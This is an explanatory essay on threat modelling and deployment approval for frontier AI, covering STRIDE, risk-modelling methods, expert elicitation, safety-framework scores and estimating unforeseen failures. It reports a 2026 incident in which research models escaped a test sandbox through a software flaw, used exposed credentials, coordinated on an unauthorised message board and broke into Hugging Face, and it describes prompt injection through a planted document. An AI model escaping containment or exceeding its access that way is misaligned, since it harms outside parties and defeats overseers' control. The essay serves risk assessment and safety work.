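# Threat Modelling and Deployment Approval for Advanced AI: Can It Guarantee Safety, and What Are the Alternatives?

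## Threat modelling and the decision to release an AI model

Threat modelling is the practice of listing the ways someone could attack a system, or the system could do harm, so that its makers can test for and guard against each one. It comes from computer security, and AI developers now apply it to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Before releasing such a model, a developer draws up a threat model, which is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and with what result. Many writers on AI call this a risk model. The developer then designs tests based on that account and weighs the results when deciding whether to release the model.

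Security engineers first used threat modelling to catch design flaws while they were still cheap to fix. Judging whether a frontier model is safe to release is a more demanding use of the method. It is far from obvious that a threat model can guarantee safety, however much money, time and expertise the company or government approving the release puts into it.

### Origins in computer security

The first written method came from Microsoft. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for an internal company journal, recommended that every product team look for threats during the design phase. It also defined three terms that people often confuse. A threat is anything that could happen, by malice or otherwise, with a bad effect on the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness.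 For example, sending unencrypted passwords over a network is a vulnerability, impersonation of the user is the threat, and listening in on the line and reusing the password is the attack.

Experts had analysed threats before 1999, but they mostly handed over their conclusions. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, Kohnfelder and Garg were the first to structure the process of finding threats, so that other people could do it too. Their paper stayed out of public view for more than a decade. The scheme in it, STRIDE, takes its name from six kinds of threat:

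- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. A web page imitates the computer's log-on screen, and the user types a password into it.
- Tampering is changing data without permission, as when an intruder quietly alters a sensitive file.
- Repudiation is doing something and being able to deny it. A user sends a message, later claims not to have sent it, and nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure is letting people see what they should not, such as a colleague's private file.
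- Denial of service makes a system unusable for a while. One program takes up all the processing time and everyone else waits.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one was never given: an ordinary user becomes an administrator and can then do anything.

The categories overlap, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that they are not a rigorous classification. For example, an intruder with an administrator's powers can also tamper with data. Kohnfelder and Garg also named dangers that software could not fully address. They wrote that there was "very little we can do" against a rogue administrator.

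STRIDE helps with one of the four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The security consultant Adam Shostack, who developed the questions between 2006 and 2014, thinks they apply to almost anything, including crossing a busy street. The pedestrian wants to reach the other side, a car might come, and waiting for a gap removes most of the danger. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) lists the possible answers to the third question: reduce a risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. Shostack prefers to word the last question as "Did we do a good job?", partly because "good enough" is hard to assess. The difference in wording matters little to a team shipping office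 software, but deciding what is good enough is most of the problem for someone approving a frontier model.

Threat modelling as practised at Microsoft had modest aims. Engineers drew a diagram of how data moved through a product, usually with 10 to 150 elements, and marked the boundaries between levels of trust. They identified the STRIDE threats that each element tended to attract, chose remedies, and checked that the diagram still matched the code. Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that the purpose was to give engineers with a little security knowledge "reasonable confidence that they have found important threats". When a reviewer asked for evidence that these were the right approaches, Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful.

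### Threats to an AI system and threats from one

In AI, "threat modelling" has taken on two meanings. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) uses it to mean the study of threats to an AI system. An adversary might steal the model or its training data, poison that data so that the model learns something false, or manipulate the model's inputs. Ordinary software flaws often make these attacks possible. For instance, a bug that lets an attacker inject code can let them rewrite what the model reads and insert instructions that the model then follows. Inserting such instructions is called prompt injection. It is difficult to address with the older method of threat modelling because it exploits the model's intended function, which is to act on ordinary language. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that defenders can therefore offer only statistical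 assurances against prompt injection, whereas an older kind of injection attack on databases had a definite fix.

Others use "threat modelling" to mean the study of threats from an AI system to the world. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes threat modelling of misuse as identifying realistic ways people could use a model's abilities to do severe harm, and how much damage to expect. The paper covers four areas of risk, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. This includes loss of control, where operators cannot readily stop such a system. Mistakes are harms the AI causes unknowingly, such as overloading a power line it did not know was due for maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people,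 organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Decisions about releasing a frontier model mainly concern threats from AI systems, and in that setting "threat model" usually means an account of them.

The two senses overlap, though, because containing a dangerous model depends on the security of the computers it runs on. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, with certain safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, used it to get out of the sandbox, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also used credentials that third parties had left exposed in public. Nobody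 had told the models to attack Hugging Face; they did so while trying to solve the test.

A STRIDE analyst would recognise most of this. Breaking out of the sandbox is elevation of privilege, and using another party's credentials is spoofing. It became a safety failure because the intruder was the model under test and the victim was an outside company, which had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the immediate damage was limited. But observers called it the first real case of loss of control, and the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Shah and colleagues had already proposed that developers guard against misaligned models by treating the AI as an untrusted insider. Such an insider resembles the rogue administrator of 1999, a threat for which Microsoft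 had little to offer.

### From a list of threats to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out how developers get from a threat model to a decision. With the threshold made into a step of its own, the chain runs like this:

1. List the routes to harm. One entry might be a criminal group that uses the model to break into the control systems of a power grid.
2. Design proxy tasks, safe test tasks whose results stand in for ability at the dangerous one. Nobody can let a model loose on a real grid, so evaluators might build a small copy with similar weaknesses.
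3. Test the model, trying hard to bring out its full ability. Evaluators call this effort elicitation.
4. Compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers added safeguards or stops a release. Shah and colleagues tie each threshold to a measurable score on the tests.
5. Decide. Below the threshold, the developer may release the model as it is. Above it, the developer can add safeguards, limit access to vetted users, hold the model back or stop training it.

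A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. If the model breaks into the copy of the grid, the evaluators have observed the ability directly, but if it fails, they can only infer that it could not break into the real grid. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference rests on assumptions that developers seldom state. The real attack must require the skill that the proxy task measures, and the evaluators must have drawn out everything the model can do. Someone must also have thought of the route, since a route missing from the threat model gets no proxy task, test or threshold. The risk from such missing routes is called unmodelled risk.

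For models that do not exist yet, developers also rely on precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for a test to catch them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats thresholds as decision points for halting development, restricting deployment or putting more money into safeguards. It adds that the same ability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. A test score alone is therefore of little use in deciding whether to release a model. The decision also requires an explanation of how the ability would lead to harm in that setting, which can be missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 11% for risk modelling. The company had a threshold for help with chemical, biological,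 radiological and nuclear weapons, but its framework had no step-by-step account of how such help would lead to an attack.

### What "guarantee" can mean

People who ask whether threat modelling and deployment approval can guarantee safety may mean quite different things by a guarantee, and an argument that rules out one kind may not rule out another.

An absolute guarantee is a promise that no serious harm is possible. For the pedestrian at the busy street, it would mean nothing can hit her, whatever the drivers do.

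A bounded guarantee is a promise, with a stated level of confidence, that the probability of harm of a given severity is below a stated limit. In a hypothetical case, an approver might require 95% confidence that a model's chance of contributing to a disaster with a thousand deaths is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The limit sets how rare the disaster must be and the confidence level sets how reliable the estimate must be, so an approver could be satisfied on one and not the other. Established risk management uses similar terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of risk management as eliminating risk or reducing it to an acceptable level, and the international safety guideline the paper relies on for content defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

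A conditional guarantee promises that a system is safe against the listed threats if the listed assumptions hold. For example, cars will not hit a pedestrian at a crossing if every driver stops at the red light, but this guarantee does not cover a cyclist on the pavement. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and regulation could stop development where they fall short. One of the listed assumptions is that the threat model is complete, meaning that it leaves out no route to serious harm. Including this assumption extends the guarantee from the listed threats to all relevant threats, so the broader guarantee depends heavily on whether the threat model is in fact complete.

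### Who approves, and what needs approval

Deployment approval is a decision by a developer, regulator or other body to allow a stated use of a model under stated conditions. Approving a model for a few hundred vetted security researchers is a different decision from approving the same model for the general public.

Developers mostly approve their own models, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves, but governments have started to take part. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government and selected partners up to 30 days with a powerful model before its release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* stresses. The government has been stricter in practice. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that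 in June 2026 an export-control directive forced the developer Anthropic to take two of its top models offline, and that OpenAI had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of trusted partners, whom officials had to approve one by one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

A private body could also approve models for release, or at least do the checks that come before approval. Gao reports that Google has proposed an independent organisation, with industry support and federal supervision, to verify developers' voluntary safety audits. Anthropic has gone further and backed a government power to block the deployment of high-risk models.

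An approval process that starts at public release starts late, because a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create, because someone could steal a poorly secured model, or a capable one could break out of its containment and act by itself. Such a break-out was hypothetical when they wrote this in 2024. A research model that OpenAI kept for internal use later carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and an approval process that began at public release would not have covered that model.

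There had been warnings inside OpenAI. In May the models began using Artifactory to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that the models had coordinated the later attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in production, on the models available to customers, would have detected the activity as unsafe. To approve the research model for internal use, OpenAI would have had to decide before the first test run whether the model needed those guardrails too, what it could connect to, and who would monitor it.

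## How a threat model of an AI system is built

To judge how much an AI model adds to the danger of, say, a criminal group breaking into a power grid, someone has to divide the route to harm into steps and estimate each one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this work risk modelling and separates it into two parts. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns each scenario a likelihood and a severity. The paper uses "threat modelling" only for cases where an adversary intends the harm, though much the same tools are used for threat modelling and risk modelling.

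### From a harm to a chain of steps

One of the leading methods comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first choose a kind of harm and a unit to measure it in, which for cyber attacks is dollars of economic damage. They then list possible attackers, targets and methods of attack, using lists that security researchers already have. The list of attackers, for example, is a five-level scale from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Combining the lists gives 560 scenarios, which is far too many to model. The team drops those that history or common sense rules out, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and keeps those where AI seems likely to help the attacker.

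For each remaining scenario, modellers estimate four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They estimate attackers and attempts separately because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster.

The chance of success is broken down in the most detail, because small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, and they show defenders where to spend money. But a model of three particular ways into a network leaves out all the others. An expert estimating the overall chance that a state's hackers will get in also allows for methods that nobody has written down. Experts may also picture different attacks while estimating the small steps, so their combined figures may describe no attack that any of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues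 split a step only until an expert can estimate it.

The modeller first makes estimates for a world without AI, so that they can later calculate the marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds. These baseline estimates come from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To test whether reviewers were scrutinising the numbers, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer and one model, but most estimates of this kind are checked less.

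The modeller then looks for the steps that AI makes easier and re-estimates the quantities. Murray and colleagues do this with probabilities. They also discuss an approach in which the modeller treats any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources as a bottleneck and measures how much AI reduces the resources it requires.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Fault trees and event trees come from nuclear and aerospace engineering. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both.

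A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. For example, a hospital loses its patient records to ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays, only if an intruder gets in and the backups fail. The intruder can get in through a deceptive email or an unpatched server. Suppose the email has a 10% chance of working in a given year, the server has a 20% chance, and the backups fail 20% of the time. The email and the server form an OR gate, since either is enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28, where the subtraction avoids counting cases where both work twice. Intrusion and backup failure form an AND gate, since the harm needs both, so the chance of losing the records is 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.056.

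An event tree runs forward from a first event and branches wherever things can go well or badly. Say the hospital's staff open 1,000 malicious attachments. Filters stop 900 of them, and monitoring catches 70 of the other 100 before the intruder does any damage. Of the remaining 30, the hospital recovers from 24 using backups and loses records in 6. This tree also shows the 24 cases in which the hospital spends days restoring its systems, which a fault tree drawn for lost records would leave out.

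Both kinds of tree become awkward when one cause affects several steps. A Bayesian network handles this by linking the probabilities, so that evidence about one event changes the estimates for others. Suppose one attacker in five is skilled. A skilled attacker gets into the hospital's network with probability 0.8 and, once inside, spreads through it with probability 0.5. For an unskilled attacker the figures are 0.2 and 0.05. The overall chance that an attacker gets in is 0.32. If the hospital detects a break-in, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because skilled attackers account for half of all break-ins. The chance that the intruder will spread therefore rises from 0.14 to 0.275. This makes the chance of a break-in that spreads 0.32 times 0.275, or 8.8%. An analyst who ignored the link would multiply 0.32 by 0.14 and get about 4.5%.

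### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 200 ransomware attempts a year on small firms in a region. To succeed, they must get into a firm's network, spread to its important machines, and lock the data well enough to extract a payment. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
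| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Chance of locking the data and getting paid | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| **Successful attacks a year** | **2** | **10.8** | **5.4** |

Successful attacks rise more than fivefold, although no single input more than doubles. At $500,000 per success, yearly damage rises from $1 million to $5.4 million. An evaluator who looked at each ability separately might find none of them alarming.

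The spreading step affects the total most. If defenders brought it back to its old value of 0.2, the total would drop from 10.8 to 5.4. Bringing the getting-in step back to its old value would lower the total only to 9.

Safeguards on the AI model add another multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets past them and has the model's full help. If that probability were a quarter, the 8.8 attacks that AI adds would fall to 2.2, for a total of 4.2.

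Real estimates are much less certain than this. Suppose the experts think that, with AI, there could be 150 to 600 attempts a year, and that the chance of getting in is 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of spreading 0.2 to 0.6, and the chance of getting paid 0.05 to 0.3. The lowest values give 0.75 successful attacks a year, which is fewer than without AI, and the highest give 75.6. The high estimate is about a hundred times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of six.

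The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to see how the results vary. A common distribution, PERT, sets the average of each input at (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the inputs are independent, the average result is then 12.35 attacks rather than 10.8, because two of the ranges stretch further above the best guess than below it. The chance of getting paid has proportionally the widest range, and changing it alone from its lowest to its highest value raises the result from 3.6 to 21.6 attacks. Money for better evidence should therefore go first to estimating that chance, even though money for defence should go towards stopping the spread.

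### Where the numbers come from

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any required tactic fails.

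To connect these steps to AI, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team picked five tasks of rising difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts to suppose that this was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve, and to estimate how a given step would go for criminals with full access to that AI.

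In expert elicitation, researchers ask experts to estimate the quantities in a threat model. How they ask matters because people tend to be overconfident. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. Skilled forecasters then lead a discussion of the experts' reasons, and afterwards each expert estimates again alone. One ransomware scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of the two rounds. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

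Even these nine experts sometimes made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 1.

Human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts, and had one human expert check for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and the model estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the added risk more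 than ten times the model's. The team acknowledges that the total risk estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore all be too low.

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 were expected to do more damage than attackers without it. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the risk much further. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attacks, and in others from more effective ones.

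Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. That lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, because the lopsided ranges had pushed the average up, as in the worked example. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that AI hinders state espionage.

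Some of the models' simplifications make the risk look higher. They assume that defenders do not respond to AI-assisted attacks, and they leave out the multiplier for safeguards on the grounds that determined attackers could still get round them. Other simplifications make the risk look lower. For example, OR and AND gates normally include a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm comes about by a path missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, so their results leave out unmodelled risk.

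The team's method of choosing scenarios also favours attacks that have happened before. Experts had told the team that AI might bring new kinds of attacker, including AI agents acting by themselves. The team replied that novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The Hugging Face intrusion happened about seven months later. The team may still have been right about the risk measured in dollars, but none of its nine scenarios included an AI that attacks by itself.

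Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They see more value in publishing specific numbers, because critics can then point to the one they reject. Specific numbers are also much easier to prove wrong publicly than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware. For example, one of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice.

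### Starting from the system instead of the attack

The scenario method goes deep into a few attacks. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, chose breadth, preferring what they call "a mediocre answer to the right question". Their assessors begin with the AI system and work through a list of its aspects, which fall into four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning
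- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet
- impact domains, the parts of the world where harm would land, such as public institutions or ecosystems

For each aspect, assessors hold everything else fixed, raise that aspect to the highest level it could plausibly reach, and ask what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. For the OpenAI research model, assessors would leave its hacking skill unchanged and ask what it could do if it reached the internet.

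Assessors also consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at a task people want done. A combination of the two can be worse than either alone, so assessors then look for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together. For instance, a system that plans well but understands side effects badly might efficiently carry out an unsafe plan.

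Next they trace each route forward from the system and backward from the harm, much as event trees and fault trees do. In one example, an assistant searches a company's documents to answer questions. An attacker slips in a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends private data to an outsider.

This method deliberately uses coarse estimates. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in a likelihood band, using reference examples to keep their judgements consistent. They draw on benchmarks, attempts to make the system misbehave, inspection of its internals and comparable past events, but they have no fixed formula for converting a test score into a probability. They must also record their assumptions and how much the result depends on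 them.

When assessors disagree, they review each other's reasoning and adopt the highest reasonable estimate. Murray and colleagues instead give every expert equal weight in the simulation. Taking the highest estimate guards against underestimation, but the caution compounds if assessors do this at every step of a chain. In the ransomware example, using the top of every range gave 75.6 attacks, while using the average gave 12.35.

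Murray and colleagues say the aspect-based method is systematic but liable to produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. It also has less of a track record, as users had only begun to test its workbook when Wisakanto and colleagues published. Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that their list can capture every way AI could cause harm.

### Scenario chains and wider networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson and a different set of colleagues, proposes building the whole threat model as a Bayesian network. Murray and colleagues, who use the scenario method, also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, but theirs follows one attack from start to finish. The network in Jackson's paper covers the conditions that determine whether a type of threat has crossed a limit, including the defences, which the nine cyber models leave out.

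Jackson and colleagues compared the two methods in September 2026, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto were among the co-authors, so the methods' own developers accept the weaknesses the paper lists.

A chain of steps is easier to fill in, and it shows which step to defend. Its weakness is that the steps may depend on one another. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, which is seldom justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for each step's probability given that the previous step succeeded. They do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although better odds would presumably attract more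 of them.

A wider network can represent such links, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Where the data are poor, adding detail can make a model less reliable, because its results then depend on figures that nobody really knows.

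The workshop's participants leaned towards building several models and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still show the same one of three defences to be the most helpful. That result is more useful to someone allocating a security budget than to an approver, who needs to know how large the risk is. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios, while safety assurance calls for upper bounds. A bounded guarantee, which promises that risk stays below a stated limit, also needs an upper bound.

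More money could pay for human experts on all nine cyber scenarios instead of one, and for many more scenarios. It would also reduce the reliance on simulated experts, which is circular because language models are estimating the danger of language models. Money would help less with checking the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by giving novice hackers an AI system and measuring how much better they do, but this can correct the estimate for one step and still leave the total unverified.

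### How far developers go

Most of what AI companies publish in their safety frameworks falls well short of these methods. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the people who make the decisions. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

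Risk modelling counts as part of risk identification, where the median score was 16% and the best practices combined scored 47%. The best practices combined scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing frontier AI risk are still being developed. The EU's Code of Practice has the same difficulty, since it calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

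The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. SaferAI also scores companies on a practice for which it has developed its own method, though it publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that others can check them. The scores date from the end of 2025, and companies revise their frameworks. SaferAI found that some earlier revisions had made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification.

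The criteria also covered whether companies commit to looking for risks that nobody has yet listed, for instance through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm without limiting themselves to a set category. Most companies scored close to zero. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and have no defined process for identifying other threats.

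## Whether a threat model can be shown to be complete

A company that does commit to searching for unlisted threats faces a further problem, which is knowing when it has found them all. The argument that nobody can show a frontier model's threat model to be complete goes as follows:

1. A guarantee of safety has to cover every route to serious harm.
2. General-purpose models act in open settings, where nobody can fix in advance what tasks they will receive or what they will be able to reach.
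3. No test can show that a list of routes in an open setting is exhaustive.
4. A threat model of a general-purpose model can therefore support only a conditional guarantee, limited to the listed threats and assumptions.

Only an absolute guarantee has to cover every route to disaster. An approver who wants the yearly chance of a disaster to be below 1 in 10,000 can accept a threat model with gaps if the missing routes together add very little to that chance. But someone must then show this, which means estimating the risk from routes that nobody has described.

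The claim about open settings applies to most uses of a frontier model. A nuclear reactor has a fixed set of pumps, valves and pipes, so engineers can ask how each might fail, but a general-purpose model may draft a letter and run a company's servers on the same day. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify a system's failures in advance, which suits reactors much better than AI. A developer can close the setting by restricting what the model may do, but the model then loses much of its usefulness.

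A list of threats can be complete just because its wording is broad. "The model harms people, or helps someone else to harm them" leaves nothing out, but it is too general to show anyone what to test or guard against. A threat model has to be complete at the level of detail where an entry suggests a test or a safeguard. Sandbox escape was an obvious threat to list for OpenAI's research model, but the flaw in Artifactory that the model used to escape could not have been listed, because nobody knew about it.

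### Human attackers and autonomous systems

Barnett and Thiergart call completeness the assumption of comprehensive threat modelling. To meet their standard, a threat model must cover all exploitable routes, including any that the evaluators did not consider but that the AI could find without being noticed.

They think developers might be able to justify this assumption for misuse. Attackers can use only the routes they can find, so evaluators don't need to find every route, but they do need to be better at finding routes than the attackers and to know that they are. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains what this requires. Evaluators can work with versions of the model that have had no safety training, and can train them further for dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators lose this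 advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They can probably find more routes than amateurs can, but they may not match a hostile state, and they cannot easily check because states keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important routes.

An AI system acting by itself may notice routes to harm that a human attacker would not, because it learned from different material and in a different way. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data that spots a biological threat human experts miss. Completeness is even harder to show for future models. Barnett and Thiergart think a claim of completeness might one day be justifiable for misuse of future models, but that it is not feasible for autonomous ones, since no method can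 predict when a model will gain the ability to exploit a route its evaluators overlooked.

Capable AI makes the contrast between misuse and autonomy less sharp, because a criminal can ask the model to look for new routes. The more capable the model, the more human attackers can find. The case for completeness is therefore strongest for amateurs using a model that mostly repeats known methods, and it weakens as models get better at discovering new ones.

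Later work has not solved this problem. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed unknown risks and unprecedented events among the open problems of frontier AI risk management. Databases of past AI incidents help only a little, because they depend on voluntary reports and over-represent incidents that attracted attention. In September, Jackson and colleagues wrote that there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has long-established catalogues of attacks, and there are few past cases of loss of control to draw on. The Hugging Face intrusion had already provided a real example of AI systems finding and using a flaw that people had missed.

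### The risk outside the model

The effect of an incomplete threat model is easiest to see as a sum:

**total risk = modelled risk + unmodelled risk**

Suppose the modelled and unmodelled parts each carry a 0.001 chance of disaster per year, for a total of 0.002. (This sum double-counts years with both kinds of disaster, but the error is only one in a million.) The developer then improves its safeguards, and the modelled part falls a hundredfold, to 0.00001. A developer that published only that part would report a hundredfold improvement, although the total had fallen only by about half, to 0.00101. Even perfect safeguards against every listed route would leave a total of 0.001.

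Now suppose the developer also searches for new routes, finds half of the unmodelled risk, and reduces that half by a factor of 100 too. The total falls to 0.000515. The search only moves risk into the part the developer can measure and work on, so it does not make anyone safer by itself.

Monitoring a model's activity, limiting who can use it and being able to switch it off may stop attacks that nobody foresaw, as well as those in the threat model. But the approver cannot quantify this benefit for unforeseen attacks without knowing something about them.

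The 0.001 for the unmodelled part is invented, and in practice nobody knows the figure. Because the unmodelled part adds to the total, the modelled part alone can be enough to show that the risk is too high, so Jackson and colleagues' lower bounds are still useful. Showing that the risk is low enough requires an upper limit on the unmodelled part.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to see.

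Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions with a model, and each session shows at most one failure. They find 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. This estimate comes from comparing each session with the other 999. In exactly 12 cases, the session shows a kind of failure that none of the others do.

The estimate is rough. The bounds in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) allow its typical error with 1,000 observations to reach 2.5 percentage points in the worst case, twice the estimate in this example. The estimate is also less reliable if the developer checks it after every session and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Ordinary margins of error hold only if the number of sessions is chosen beforehand.

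*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solved the second problem with an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. The paper explains the method by describing a gambler who bets, session after session, that new kinds of failure have become rarer than some limit. The odds are against the gambler while new kinds are still common, so a large profit is strong evidence that they have become rare.

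Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions of AI coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At the start, a session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this chance had fallen below 10%.

Safety approvers care about much smaller probabilities. If testers see no new kind of failure in *n* sessions, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one in the next session is about 3/*n*. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 sessions with no new kind of failure. A model that handles a billion sessions a year could then still show unfamiliar failures in up to 100,000 of them. Most might be trivial, but the method ignores how much harm each kind of failure does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event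 too rare to show up in the sample could do unlimited damage.

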